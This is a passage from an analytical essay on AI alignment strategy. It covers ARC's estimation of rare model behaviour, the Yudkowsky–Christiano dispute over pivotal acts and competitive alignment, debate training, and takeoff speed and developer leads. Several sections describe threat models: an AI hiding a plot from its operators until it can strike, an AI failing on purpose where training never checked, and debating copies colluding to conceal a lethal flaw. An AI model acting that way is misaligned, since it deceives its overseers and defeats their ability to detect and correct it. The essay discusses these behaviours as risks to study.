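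For a network with *n* units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>. The best new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε<sup>2</sup>, so its advantage grows with width. The proof holds only for fairly high accuracy and a restricted class of activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a standard activation function, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which are the ones that matter here.

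The methods work less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* is the highest order of statistic that the algorithm tracks. With *K* = 3, doubling the depth would multiply that limit by eight. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

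A more serious limitation is that a random network has learned nothing, so it has no motives to detect. The center concedes that estimation is hard for even tiny trained networks. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. For larger systems, it plans to watch all of training, record structure as it appears, and turn the record into an explanation for the estimator. It needs to watch training because a finished network might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that a reader learns nothing from its code beyond what it does, and the same might be true of a network. The researcher who described the plan says that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way.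 He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding which behaviour to reward.

### What the method would cost

Sampling is another way to check a model, so an estimator that beats it makes checking more efficient. That doesn't by itself make the plan competitive with unaligned AI, because a careless developer can skip the check altogether. The alignment tax of the whole plan would include finding the explanation, running the estimator and retraining the model until the estimate is low enough.

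The Alignment Research Center hopes that finding the explanation will take at most a constant multiple of the time needed to train the model. If the two take equally long, the alignment tax is 100 percent, which the center considers small if it avoids a catastrophe. This standard is looser than the one in the vault problem, which allowed only a small amount of extra computation. The constant could also be far greater than one. Christiano warned in 2021 that a method with a bounded overhead might make training 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive, and that only experiments could settle which. Researchers can't run those experiments on this plan until it works on trained networks.

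Doubling the cost of training can also delay a developer. Christiano roughly estimates that the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in about a year. If two developers have the same fixed budget and one has to pay double, that one would therefore get each new system about a year later. The delay wouldn't grow with each generation, so it is less dangerous than a handicap that compounds. But it is about twice the lead over the nearest Chinese company that Scher and colleagues' estimate implies. A developer could avoid the delay by buying twice as many chips.

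## Must a research proposal say what the AI will do?

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, regardless of its job. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who proposes a way to align an AI should name the job first. In the 2022 conversation, he compared alignment researchers to start-up founders. A founder talks about a new database, Yudkowsky asks who the customer is, and the founder goes back to describing the technology. In an alignment proposal, the "customer" is what the system has to accomplish in the real world.

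He thinks researchers avoid the question because it is hard. Adjusting a training method feels like progress. But many answers about what the system should do make people uncomfortable, and looking for one forces them to admit they have no solution yet.

### What goes wrong without a target

A defender of Yudkowsky's question listed several mistakes it is meant to catch. One is to imagine a strong system when someone calls a proposal useless, and a weak system when someone calls the same proposal dangerous.

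Suppose a researcher proposes an AI that only answers questions. A critic objects that this won't stop the next laboratory from building something lethal, and the researcher replies that people could ask the AI how to build molecular machines. The critic then objects that an AI able to design such machines could hide something deadly in the design, and the researcher replies that the AI is only a better search engine. Each reply sounds reasonable, but they can't both be true of the same system.

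Saying what the AI will do forces the researcher to choose, and it also saves the critic work. Yudkowsky's 2018 criticism of Christiano's approach was very long, and the defender explained that this was partly because the approach could go several ways. Yudkowsky thought each would fail for a different reason, so he had to discuss them separately.

Asking what the AI will do can also reveal that a plan makes the AI reason about human minds when the job doesn't require it, or that the plan takes too long. Someone who considers that a first AGI would have to do its job within months will notice that a plan needing ten years of testing is too slow.

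These are good reasons to settle how capable the system must be, but they don't show that its job must be a pivotal act. A proposal could instead say that the AI will do the jobs people would otherwise give to unaligned AI, about as well. That also settles how capable the system must be, and Christiano's 2018 benchmark makes the answer fairly exact. A researcher who accepts the benchmark also can't switch between a strong system and a weak one. To get from the customer question to a pivotal act, Yudkowsky still needs his separate argument that nothing smaller would save anyone.

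### Passwords

One reader of the 2022 exchange answered with an imaginary conversation about computer security. Alice wants to improve passwords with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. Bob interrupts to ask what she wants her system to do, and she says she wants people to be able to prove who they are. Bob asks whether they will then do good or bad things. Alice doesn't know, but she thinks the world is generally better off if people can prove who they are, and the reader agrees. By the same reasoning, a better way to specify what an AI should do will probably help, whatever people use it for, because people generally don't want to die.

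One participant objected that doing good lies outside the scope of authentication but is the whole point of alignment. Another replied that successful technologies have always depended on dividing a problem into parts. They proposed that AI researchers work out how to get an AI to pursue any given set of values, and that somebody else decide which values those should be.

An alignment proposal that doesn't say what the AI will do seems less flawed than it first appears. Alignment, in the sense of getting a system to do what its users intend, doesn't specify what they intend, so a method for it could serve a hospital or a dictator. That seems a poor reason to reject the method, since neither could control the system without it.

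But Alice does have to say how powerful an AI her method is meant for, which the comparison with cryptography leaves out. A cryptographer needn't know what people will write in their messages, but must know what an attacker can do, such as how many passwords a computer can guess in a second. A password scheme that withstands an amateur may not withstand an intelligence agency. In the same way, a method that keeps a chatbot honest may not work on an AI that can design molecular machinery. Yudkowsky asks for much more than a statement of how powerful the AI will be, but that part of his demand is the hardest to refuse.

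The history of passwords offers some support to both sides. According to another participant, the first shared computers used passwords to keep users out of each other's files. Administrators then misused the stored list, so engineers began storing the output of a one-way function instead. Attackers prepared tables of common passwords, so engineers required more complicated ones, and later a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Each time, engineers drew on ideas already produced by academics and others, who didn't need to know which ones would matter. But engineers learned which ideas to use from break-ins that everyone survived, and Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect less help of that kind with AI.

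### A crystal ball in 1800

Christiano replied that if people use aligned AI for most kinds of work, what AI does in 2030 should be about as complicated as what humans did in 2020. But he thinks Yudkowsky wants a much simpler story about the future and is unhappy with anything else.

Christiano imagined somebody in 1800 with a crystal ball that shows the year 2000. This person could see offices, airports and power stations, but would describe them badly. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's way of detecting people who have no concrete picture would basically not work on such a person. The problem is worse because Yudkowsky likes to ask about the period when AI greatly exceeds humanity. AI systems would mostly shape that world, whether things were going well or badly, so Christiano compared describing it to someone in 1600 talking about 2000. He still thought it meaningful to talk concretely about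 such a world, as long as people remember how little they know when they judge whether a story is realistic.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a complicated answer as a sign of confusion, but a weaker reply to a request for an example. Someone designing a safety valve for steam boilers in 1800 could not have predicted the railways, but could have said what pressure the valve had to release. An example can be wrong about the future and still reveal that a design lacks something it needs. Christiano's own toy cases work this way. He objects to demanding one simple story of the whole future and taking the lack of one as proof that a researcher hasn't thought.

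A definition of success can also be broad and still guide research. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* counts it as success if people keep superintelligent systems under control and get them to perform the tasks people want, even if the systems don't share human values. It also warns that a route which avoids disaster but gives up the main benefits of superintelligence may not be sustainable. With this definition, researchers can assess whether people can safely get useful work out of a system without first specifying which piece of work would save the world.

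### Theory before applications

Another participant argued that basic theory doesn't need applications the way start-ups need customers. On this view, people should ask whether an alignment technique teaches them something, and the lack of a known use is only a weak reason to give it lower priority. Uses may appear much later, when enough pieces of understanding fit together, though most pieces will never have one. Trying to predict which pieces will matter is mostly hopeless.

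A machine learning technique can look like a general advance when it only suits the system on which it was developed. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Colin Raffel recalls testing proposed improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. When he and his colleagues moved the improvements to a new implementation, most gave no benefit. Two exceptions, one of them the mixture-of-experts design, have lasted. Raffel recommends trying new methods on many models and in many applications. His example concerns engineering methods rather than theory, so it doesn't show that theory needs a use.

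A participant in the 2022 exchange reached a similar compromise from the other direction. They argued that someone who wants general understanding should keep several uses in mind, because a single use encourages a narrow solution and no use gives too little guidance. Another participant wanted a couple of examples of how people would use the whole thing from beginning to end. That participant was often frustrated by voting theorists who perfect how a voting method handles rare cases, when the real obstacle is finding a simple method that anyone will adopt. The participant conceded that AI probably does need the complicated theory, but said it has to bear on something with a chance of helping.

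*The Plan* makes a related argument about experiments. A company that tests changes to its website won't become profitable if it measures the wrong thing, however many tests it runs. Trial and error works only for people who understand their goal well enough to recognise a step towards it, and *The Plan* claims that alignment researchers don't yet. This supports asking researchers for a target, but it also suggests that many can't give a good answer today and that pressing them will produce bad ones. They may first have to do theory without a particular application in mind.

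### Plans and research to reduce confusion

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was being inconsistent, because he had defended basic theory in an earlier essay about rocketry and MIRI had spent years working on such theory. One reader asked whether anybody should give MIRI money, since its donors can't say concretely what it will do to help alignment. The same reader argued that people working together on a large problem constantly give each other tools for uses they can't foresee, and that making them feel foolish about this discourages groundwork.

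Bensinger answered that Bob, the composite researcher in the conversation, was describing how to design and align an actual AGI, whereas MIRI's researchers studied gaps in theory because they had no idea how to do alignment. They hoped that better theory would show them what to do next. For example, MIRI worked on how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theory assumes a sharp boundary between agent and world. Researchers can work on this problem without specifying what an AI will be used for.

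In MIRI's 2017 chain of steps, Bob's plan is part of building a minimal aligned AGI, while MIRI's theory is part of an earlier step, choosing a design that people can align. A plan for building an AGI can rely on an impossible combination of strength and safety without anyone noticing, so whoever proposes it needs to specify what the AGI will do. Research to reduce confusion doesn't have this problem because it doesn't promise a system.

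The distinction answers the charge of inconsistency and removes pure theory from the dispute. Much of the other work remains in dispute, because techniques such as amplification fall between the two kinds. Their inventors hope developers will eventually train systems this way, so they claim more than a gain in understanding, but they aren't proposing to build a particular AGI next year. Even Bob's case is unclear, since the reader who had raised the rocketry essay took Bob's opening words, "let's suppose", to mean that he was thinking aloud rather than presenting a plan.

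The most workable rule is probably to make researchers say what the AI will do only when their claim depends on it. A researcher who claims "This experiment shows how models learn to deceive" doesn't need to say what the AI will be used for, but one who claims "This method would make an AGI safe" should state at least the AGI's level of capability, since the claim may be true of one AGI and false of another.

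Exempting theory has a drawback too, because a research programme with no specified use can continue for years without any particular result showing that it has failed. MIRI had only its own judgement to rely on when it gave up on its 2017 research directions.

### Which worlds to plan for

Yudkowsky's demand would still make sense if researchers could save more lives by preparing for a world where competitive alignment is impossible. Pivotal-act plans assume little about how easy alignment is, so a plan that needs only a single well-behaved machine might still work in that world.

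How much this matters depends on the probability of such a world and how much a researcher can change there. Suppose, for illustration, that competitive alignment is possible in 80 percent of the futures a researcher considers plausible, and that a year of work on it raises the chance of survival in those futures by one percentage point. The overall chance of survival then rises by 0.8 points. Work on a pivotal act that helps only in the other 20 percent would be the better choice if it raised the chance of survival there by more than four points. If the probabilities were reversed, it would need to raise that chance by more than a quarter of a point. Christiano and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on how to do this calculation but choose different work because they assign different probabilities.

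Pivotal-act plans assume little about alignment, but they assume a great deal about the people who carry them out. MIRI required a project with strong secrecy, ample resources, a substantial lead and "trustworthy command". In the discussion under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, someone from MIRI explained that trustworthy command meant, among other things, that non-technical leaders would not object if the technical leaders decided to delete the code or abort the project. Few companies that have spent billions of dollars on a model meet these requirements. A plan that works under the hardest technical conditions may work only if institutional conditions are the most favorable, and any estimate of its chance of success should include the probability of getting them.

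Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, defends spreading effort widely. He argues that a sequence of actions can change the world greatly without any one of them being pivotal, just as a sum can be large without containing any large number. He also doubts that people can predict where the decisive obstacle will be in a project as uncertain as alignment. He doesn't think history shows that people reliably find such obstacles by thinking rather than by trying many things and seeing what works. If the obstacle could be in many places, success at any one of them rules it out, and failure is evidence that the obstacle is there.

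Xu adds a warning for both camps. Someone who wants to reduce a sum of numbers should work where effort reduces the total fastest, which isn't always on the biggest number. So the size of the problem that a pivotal act would solve doesn't justify working on one unless the work makes success noticeably more likely. Small, dependable improvements aren't worth pursuing merely because they are improvements, either. Xu does think that anyone who believes they have found the obstacle should work on it, which would include Yudkowsky.

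### A tidy problem that may be harder

A critic of the term "pivotal act" thinks it distorts this choice. The critic applies the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction", which means replacing a vague, messy problem with a clear one that is actually harder. Reducing the risk from AI is messy because it involves companies, governments, training methods and a good deal of luck. Inventing tiny robots that destroy GPUs is a clear task, and people can have a satisfying argument about whether it would work, but the critic suspects it is also harder. The critic challenged readers to name any pivotal acts, or even pivotal events, from the past three billion years.

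Bensinger thinks the concrete problem only looks harder, because people who name a sequence of events can see the difficulties that a vague plan hides. He considers it a mistake to choose a concrete plan too early, but he thinks people worried about AI have mostly made the opposite mistake of staying vague, which lets them avoid unpleasant trade-offs.

The critic answered that a good outcome might come through pressures that grow gradually. For instance, if aligned systems perform better, or if alignment tools also help engineers design better products, developers will have commercial reasons to use them. The critic claimed only that these pressures could become strong without any single event that people recognised as important at the time, not that they would be enough. A defender of the term replied that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people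 carried out all of them.

That reply is a fair test, and people who favour a collection of small measures should have to pass it. But the critic also noticed a habit of thought that affects daily research. People divide actions into pivotal ones and the rest, then call systems "strong" if they can perform a pivotal act and "weak" if they can't. They go on to class tools for inspecting a network as useful for weak systems and useless for strong ones. Nearly every quantity that could vary smoothly ends up treated as a yes or a no, and a tool that works on systems somewhat stronger than today's gets no credit. Sometimes that conclusion will be right, but justifying it takes evidence of how the tool performs as systems improve, which the labels don't provide.

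### One proposal under both tests

Debate is a method for training a model to give honest answers to questions that people can't answer alone. Two copies of the model defend different answers and criticise each other. A human judge picks a winner, and training rewards that copy. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let the judge tell which copy is right without being able to work out the answer.

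A researcher who has a pivotal act in mind starts by choosing a job, such as designing a molecular machine that does one thing and then stops. In debate, two copies of the AI argue before a human judge, who must reject the design if it contains something lethal. Debate could fail here because the argument depends on chemistry that no person understands, or because keeping the lethal part serves both copies' goals and neither mentions it. A single such failure could leave no chance to try again. Debate also rewards the AI for predicting what will persuade a person, which is dangerous knowledge that it doesn't need to design the machine. The researcher might therefore replace the human judge with laboratory tests or automatic checks wherever possible, or abandon debate for this job.

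A researcher aiming for competitive alignment compares a model trained by debate with one trained to produce whatever people rate highly. The main danger is that the debating model has learned something it can't argue for, as AlphaFold might have about a protein. If the judge disregards such knowledge, the system loses to less careful rivals, but if the judge simply trusts it, the debate has achieved nothing. The researcher would look for the simplest question where the model has an answer it can't argue for, then try to change the rules of debate so that the honest side wins.

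This researcher also has to estimate the cost. Suppose training takes 100,000 debates and a judge needs ten minutes for each. Judging them all would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. Rating the same answers at one minute each would take about ten months. Either way, the labor would cost little compared with a leading model, and the developer pays for it only once. But if the finished system had to hold a debate before every decision in a factory, the cost would continue for as long as the system was used, and a competitor who skipped the debates would gain a small advantage every day.

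| | With a pivotal act in mind | With competitive alignment in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researcher asks | Can debate make a system strong enough for this one job safe to use? | Does a debate-trained system do what unaligned AI would do, about as well and as cheaply, without turning on people? |
| What would make debate fail | A lethal flaw gets past the judge; the two copies cooperate; the model becomes too good at manipulating people | The liar wins; the model has useful knowledge that it can't defend in argument; debates slow down everyday work |
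| What the researcher can accept | High cost, slow answers and uselessness at every other job | Weakness at designing molecular machines, if unaligned AI built with the same technology is no better at it |
| What the researcher does next | Replace human judgement with physical or automatic checks, or drop debate for this job | Find the simplest knowledge that debate can't bring out, change the rules and measure the remaining loss |

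The two researchers would also judge the same partial success differently. Suppose debate works for mathematics and software but not for military or business strategy. A researcher aiming at competitive alignment would count this as progress with a known gap to close, while one aiming at a pivotal act might find it either sufficient or useless, depending on whether the chosen task needs strategy. Or suppose developers make the AI do nothing whenever the judge can't decide. That rule might suit someone planning a single task, but a company or an army that adopted it would be at a disadvantage in every difficult decision against rivals without the rule.

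Both researchers would abandon debate in its current form if skilled liars regularly beat honest debaters before careful judges. They could test this together today on models far too weak for either purpose, though a good result would reassure them less than a bad one would worry them.

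## Will one developer gain a decisive lead?

A pivotal act is possible only if someone is in a position to perform it. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, one AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, while every rival is months behind. Its owners can then act before anyone can respond, or, if they failed to align it, the system can act for itself. Its first large action may determine the future. In a slow takeoff, many companies improve similar systems year by year, and a single system may never get far enough ahead to do this.

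The commenter who traced Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act to a hard takeoff also explained why competitive systems would help little if one occurred. Aligned AI might match unaligned AI in factories, laboratories and armies this year, but that won't help if an unaligned system can multiply its power next month and the aligned ones can't safely do the same. The commenter asked Christiano whether "competitive" meant staying competitive through a jump that large. If it does, competitive alignment is at least as hard as anything Yudkowsky asks for.

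In a gradual takeoff, by contrast, even a pivotal act would require a competitive system, because other AI systems would already have taken the easy opportunities. Yudkowsky expects sudden gains, but one reader who shares that expectation pointed out that his argument doesn't depend on them. People survive a gradual takeoff only if AI becomes useful enough to protect them before it becomes dangerous enough to kill them, and the danger could come first even if progress is smooth.

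### Christiano's accelerating growth

In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 percent he took as the current rate. He expects weaker AI to transform the world before anyone builds a very powerful system.

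Economic history is part of his reason. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long world output took to double, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong compiled. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, the next took about 600, the one that ended in 1860 took 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output *x* follows a hyperbola:

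d*x*/d*t* = *kx*<sup>2</sup>, which gives *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*))

Here *k* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the curve goes to infinity. Output doubles whenever half of the remaining time has passed. With eight years left, the next three doublings take four years, two years and one year, so a hyperbola passes Christiano's test. But real output can't become infinite, and doubling times have lengthened since 1975, first to 20 years and then to more than 20. The history therefore supports Christiano only if AI restores the earlier acceleration.

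Christiano had also believed that no past acceleration was abrupt enough to fail a scaled version of his test. A check of one dataset found two that were, both around the agricultural revolution. He conceded the point but remained sceptical of the numbers, which for such early dates are mostly guesses about population.

Christiano also argues from technology that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that merely transformed it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Similarly, AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, and will speed up human researchers only gradually. He names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception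 to the historical pattern.

### Yudkowsky's sharp gains

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online discussion. He accepts that a slightly worse system nearly always comes first, but not that its effect is only slightly smaller. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, the same reactor was only slightly worse and could not.

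Yudkowsky thinks that when AI improves AI, a small gain in research ability could turn improvements that die out into improvements that compound. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction shrinks to about a 22,000th of its original size after 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

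His other main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He thinks chimps have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10 percent of humans' effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness, whereas developers will optimise AI for usefulness at every stage. Christiano therefore thinks an AI at the equivalent of the chimp stage would be nothing like a chimp, and would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

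Yudkowsky replies that evolution never selected humans for nuclear engineering either, yet the abilities that helped them chip hand axes and outwit each other were enough for it. So at least one kind of mind becomes capable in many fields at once after a fairly small change, and AI developers may come across another.

This shows that such a jump is possible, but gives little evidence of how likely one is in AI. Yudkowsky himself said he couldn't rule out that AI with broad but shallow abilities would have a huge effect before anyone found the deeper kind. He also thought that current training methods somewhat favor that outcome.

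Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects can also change suddenly when it crosses a threshold in the outside world. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of a plot from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before striking. Regulation creates another threshold. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if officials take months to approve it. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass the officials kills everyone.

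Christiano doubts that a capable AI could hide its abilities. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects strongly against any system that holds back. He also argues that before an AI can design nanotechnology, people will have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive. The researcher who prefers the phrase "AI defense system" found a gap in this argument. Developers may train an AI on subjects where data is plentiful and then use it on a subject where data is scarce. The AI could fail on purpose there, because training never selected against failing at that subject.

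### A second growth curve

That researcher also described a middle case, starting from Christiano's own account of how one technology replaces another. Christiano imagines several smooth curves, with the world always on the highest. A new method starts out worse than the old one, so when it overtakes the old one, progress speeds up without any jump in the level of technology. The researcher applies this to self-improvement, using one hyperbola for AI that helps with AI research in mundane ways, such as improving researchers' tools, and a second for AI designed as well as possible to improve itself.

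Suppose, for illustration, that output after *t* years is 20/(20 − *t*) on the first curve and 2/(11 − *t*) on the second. The second curve starts at less than a fifth of the first, and they meet after ten years, when both equal 2. Output then follows the second curve, so its growth rate goes from 10 percent a year to 100 percent, and the explosion that had seemed ten years away is only one year away. After taking ten years to double, output doubles again in six months. This takeoff fails Christiano's test even though output never jumps.

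The middle case makes it hard to choose a research target. Until the curves cross, the world would look much as Christiano predicts, with widespread AI and several developers at similar levels. Then one developer might move to the second curve, and its lead would depend on how quickly the others could follow.

Nobody has observed this second curve. The researcher believes in it because of theoretical models, and also thinks AI still lacks several algorithmic properties that humans have, each of which might bring a spurt of progress when added. Because of this belief, the researcher expects transformative AI later than Christiano or Yudkowsky does. Christiano considers self-improvement no more special than any other ability, and his dispute with the researcher depends on that assumption.

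### Christiano's changing odds

When he wrote the 2018 essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 30 percent chance by his own test. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 percent in the discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In 2026, a participant in another online discussion said Christiano had told them a few days earlier that a slow takeoff was only 40 percent likely. This report is second-hand, but it fits the trend in his earlier estimates. If it is accurate, he no longer expects a slow takeoff as he defined it.

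He still doesn't share Yudkowsky's view, however. When he raised his estimate to between 40 and 50 percent, he said that almost all of that probability lay in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. He had earlier given 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme worlds that Yudkowsky imagines. By the time he raised his overall estimate, his estimate for the abrupt scenarios Bensinger had discussed was below 10 percent and falling.

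In a simple model he used, a gradual takeoff can easily count as either slow or fast. Suppose AI can replace people in any job, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then goes from two units to four. Over the previous four years the total grew from about one unit to two, so with a little human growth the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do. The total has then grown by only about half in four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI improved steadily throughout.

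Christiano thinks several features of the real economy would slow the takeoff, including that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of this, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. The person he was answering thought the effect was small enough to ignore.

The test is also an indirect measure of what matters for a pivotal act. One critic has argued that people could lose their chance to influence the outcome before economic growth speeds up at all. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, instead measures takeoff by how long AI will need to go from being readily able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Slow regulators would not affect this measure,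 but it doesn't show whether one company would reach full automation alone or ten would reach it together.

### How far ahead the leader is

The best public evidence about leads comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

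These figures make the race look closer than it was, because they count a change even when a company overtakes its own best model. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models that Epoch lists between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took the lead twice, for 16 days and 23 days, and Anthropic took it in June 2026. Before then, OpenAI had led about 94 percent of the time.

OpenAI's lead was persistent but never large. In April 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, nearly six points above any other company's model. The record has risen by about 14 points a year, so the lead was about five months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it less than seven weeks later by under a point, well within the margin of error.

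Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. OpenAI had first passed that score a little over four months earlier.

Models that anyone can download also trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. They scored eight points lower on average, a gap that would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year, so the size of the lag depends partly on how one measures it.

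All these comparisons leave out systems that companies haven't released. Epoch's data, for example, includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician, but no score for it. Yudkowsky expects the system that ends the world to be a research prototype far more advanced than anything on sale. A company could have such a prototype while its products looked no better than its rivals', so close competition between released models is only weak evidence against his view.

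How much more powerful the leader is depends on both the length of its lead and how fast AI is improving. The table below gives the leader's power as a multiple of the follower's. It simplifies by assuming that all developers follow the same exponential path and that "power" is a single quantity.

| Time for AI's power to double | Lead of seven weeks | Lead of four months | Lead of seven months |
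| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| One month | 3 | 16 | 128 |
| One week | 128 | About 170,000 | Over a billion |

The average Chinese lag of seven months is a modest handicap at the slowest pace of takeoff, but even a seven-week lag might be decisive at the fastest. Leads as short as today's therefore support Christiano's view only if takeoff is also slow.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

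If AI were already improving itself rapidly, progress should be accelerating. It did accelerate once, in April 2024, when the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. People finding a better method would explain the speedup without any self-improvement by AI.

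The change somewhat resembles one curve overtaking another. Before September 2024 the record was 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, then scored 136.6. That 6.6-point gain was more than a year's progress for models without reasoning, which have improved by six points a year. DeepSeek-R1 was the first model from another company to beat o1-mini, a little over four months later. OpenAI gained an advantage from a new method, but a rival caught up long before that advantage could become decisive.

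Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen in a straight line since then. This counts against the idea that AI is already driving a rapid loop of self-improvement, though not conclusively. The index has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points could reflect accelerating growth in what the systems can do. AI may also be speeding up research just enough to make up for problems getting harder.

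In 2026, a writer reassessing Yudkowsky's 2022 essay argued that the sharp gain it predicted had not arrived, even though companies were already using AI very heavily in their own research. This didn't surprise one reader, in whose view models working alone had only just stopped repeating themselves without making progress, and people still had to judge their results. While AI still needs that help, its progress can't show what would happen once it no longer does.

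### What would favour each side

Christiano thinks the most informative number is probably how much revenue advanced AI earns before it becomes transformative. When he revised his odds, he guessed that this revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing perhaps two- to fourfold each year. If it reaches tens of trillions first, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely by his test. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counts as slow depends on how one values speculative investments in AI.

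Revenue that started at $5 billion and tripled every year would take about seven years to pass $10 trillion. By this test, a fast takeoff is therefore more likely if transformative AI arrives sooner. Christiano's most likely date for it was in the 2030s. Another forecaster expects superintelligence within a few years, and concludes that AI won't be widely used for long enough before then to double the economy.

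Ordinary economic growth is not yet evidence for one man's forecast over the other's, because Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary until the end and Christiano expects it to be ordinary for some time. World output doubling in four years would count heavily against Yudkowsky's forecast, but he has said it wouldn't change his conclusion, since a later system could still kill everyone.

Evidence about leads would help more directly in choosing between research targets. If one company's system suddenly pulled far ahead and rivals still couldn't match it a year later, a pivotal act would look much more feasible, and competitive systems would look like poor protection. If rivals kept matching each advance within a few months even after AI had taken over most AI research, Yudkowsky's picture of a single runaway system would become hard to defend. Outsiders could recognise either pattern in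 time only if companies disclosed how capable their unreleased systems were.

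## Is equal capability enough for defence?

If rivals keep matching each other's advances, no single system gains control of the future, but people may still not be safe. Bensinger objected in the 2022 thread that attackers may have the advantage even when aligned systems are as powerful as unaligned ones. If people simply carried on in that situation, their survival would depend on no misaligned system finding a way to kill everyone.

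If Bensinger is right, research on competitive alignment could succeed completely and the world would still need a pivotal act.

### Terrorism and subjective time

Christiano objected to the suggestion that misaligned systems would "just happen" not to find a way to kill everyone. He replied that one could say the same of terrorists. Attacks will get easier over time, but he expects vulnerability to grow gradually.

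Christiano thinks societies will respond to dangerous technologies much as they do now. He expects them to build protection against particular threats, of which bioterrorism is the most pressing in the near term, and to use laws and treaties to keep the worst technologies out of most people's hands. Where no narrow agreement can contain a technology, he thinks states will need broader agreements and perhaps a strong world government, and that they will eventually reach that stage. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) had already accepted that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, though he thought the work was still very valuable. He and Bensinger therefore agree that matching the capabilities of unaligned AI doesn't make the world safe for ever, but they disagree about how long it helps.

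Christiano measures that period in "subjective time", which counts how much thinking and acting gets done rather than how many calendar years pass. He argues that if machines do most of the world's work much faster than people can, the two years from 2045 to 2047 may hold more deliberation than the previous twenty. This is his answer to pessimists who doubt that people who haven't solved their problems by 2045 would solve them by 2047. He guesses that the first five years after AI transforms the economy will amount to many subjective millennia. For five years to contain even one subjective millennium, the world would have to run at an average of 200 times its present speed.

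For this to count, the AI only has to represent human interests well enough that "the AI had 100 years to think" is meaningful, even if it doesn't think as a human would. Christiano adds that without such an AI, people don't have competitive alignment and are probably dead anyway.

Subjective time weakens the argument that humanity must solve the whole problem before AGI arrives. It does much less to show that defenders win, because attackers get the extra time too and can use it to develop weapons. Some kinds of protection also can't speed up very much. For example, governments still have to agree to a treaty even if AI can draft it in a second.

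One critic raised the related problem that aligned systems will fall behind if they wait for slow humans to settle questions people want to decide for themselves, such as how an AI may safely improve itself. Unaligned systems have no reason to join a pact to wait. In that discussion, Christiano's case depended on the claim that if people haven't solved their coordination problems before AI arrives, they have at least an even chance of solving them between its arrival and a catastrophe. The critic thought this far too high. Christiano had argued that AI could help coordination as much as it helps destruction, but that doesn't by itself imply even odds.

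### Copying the attacker's strategy

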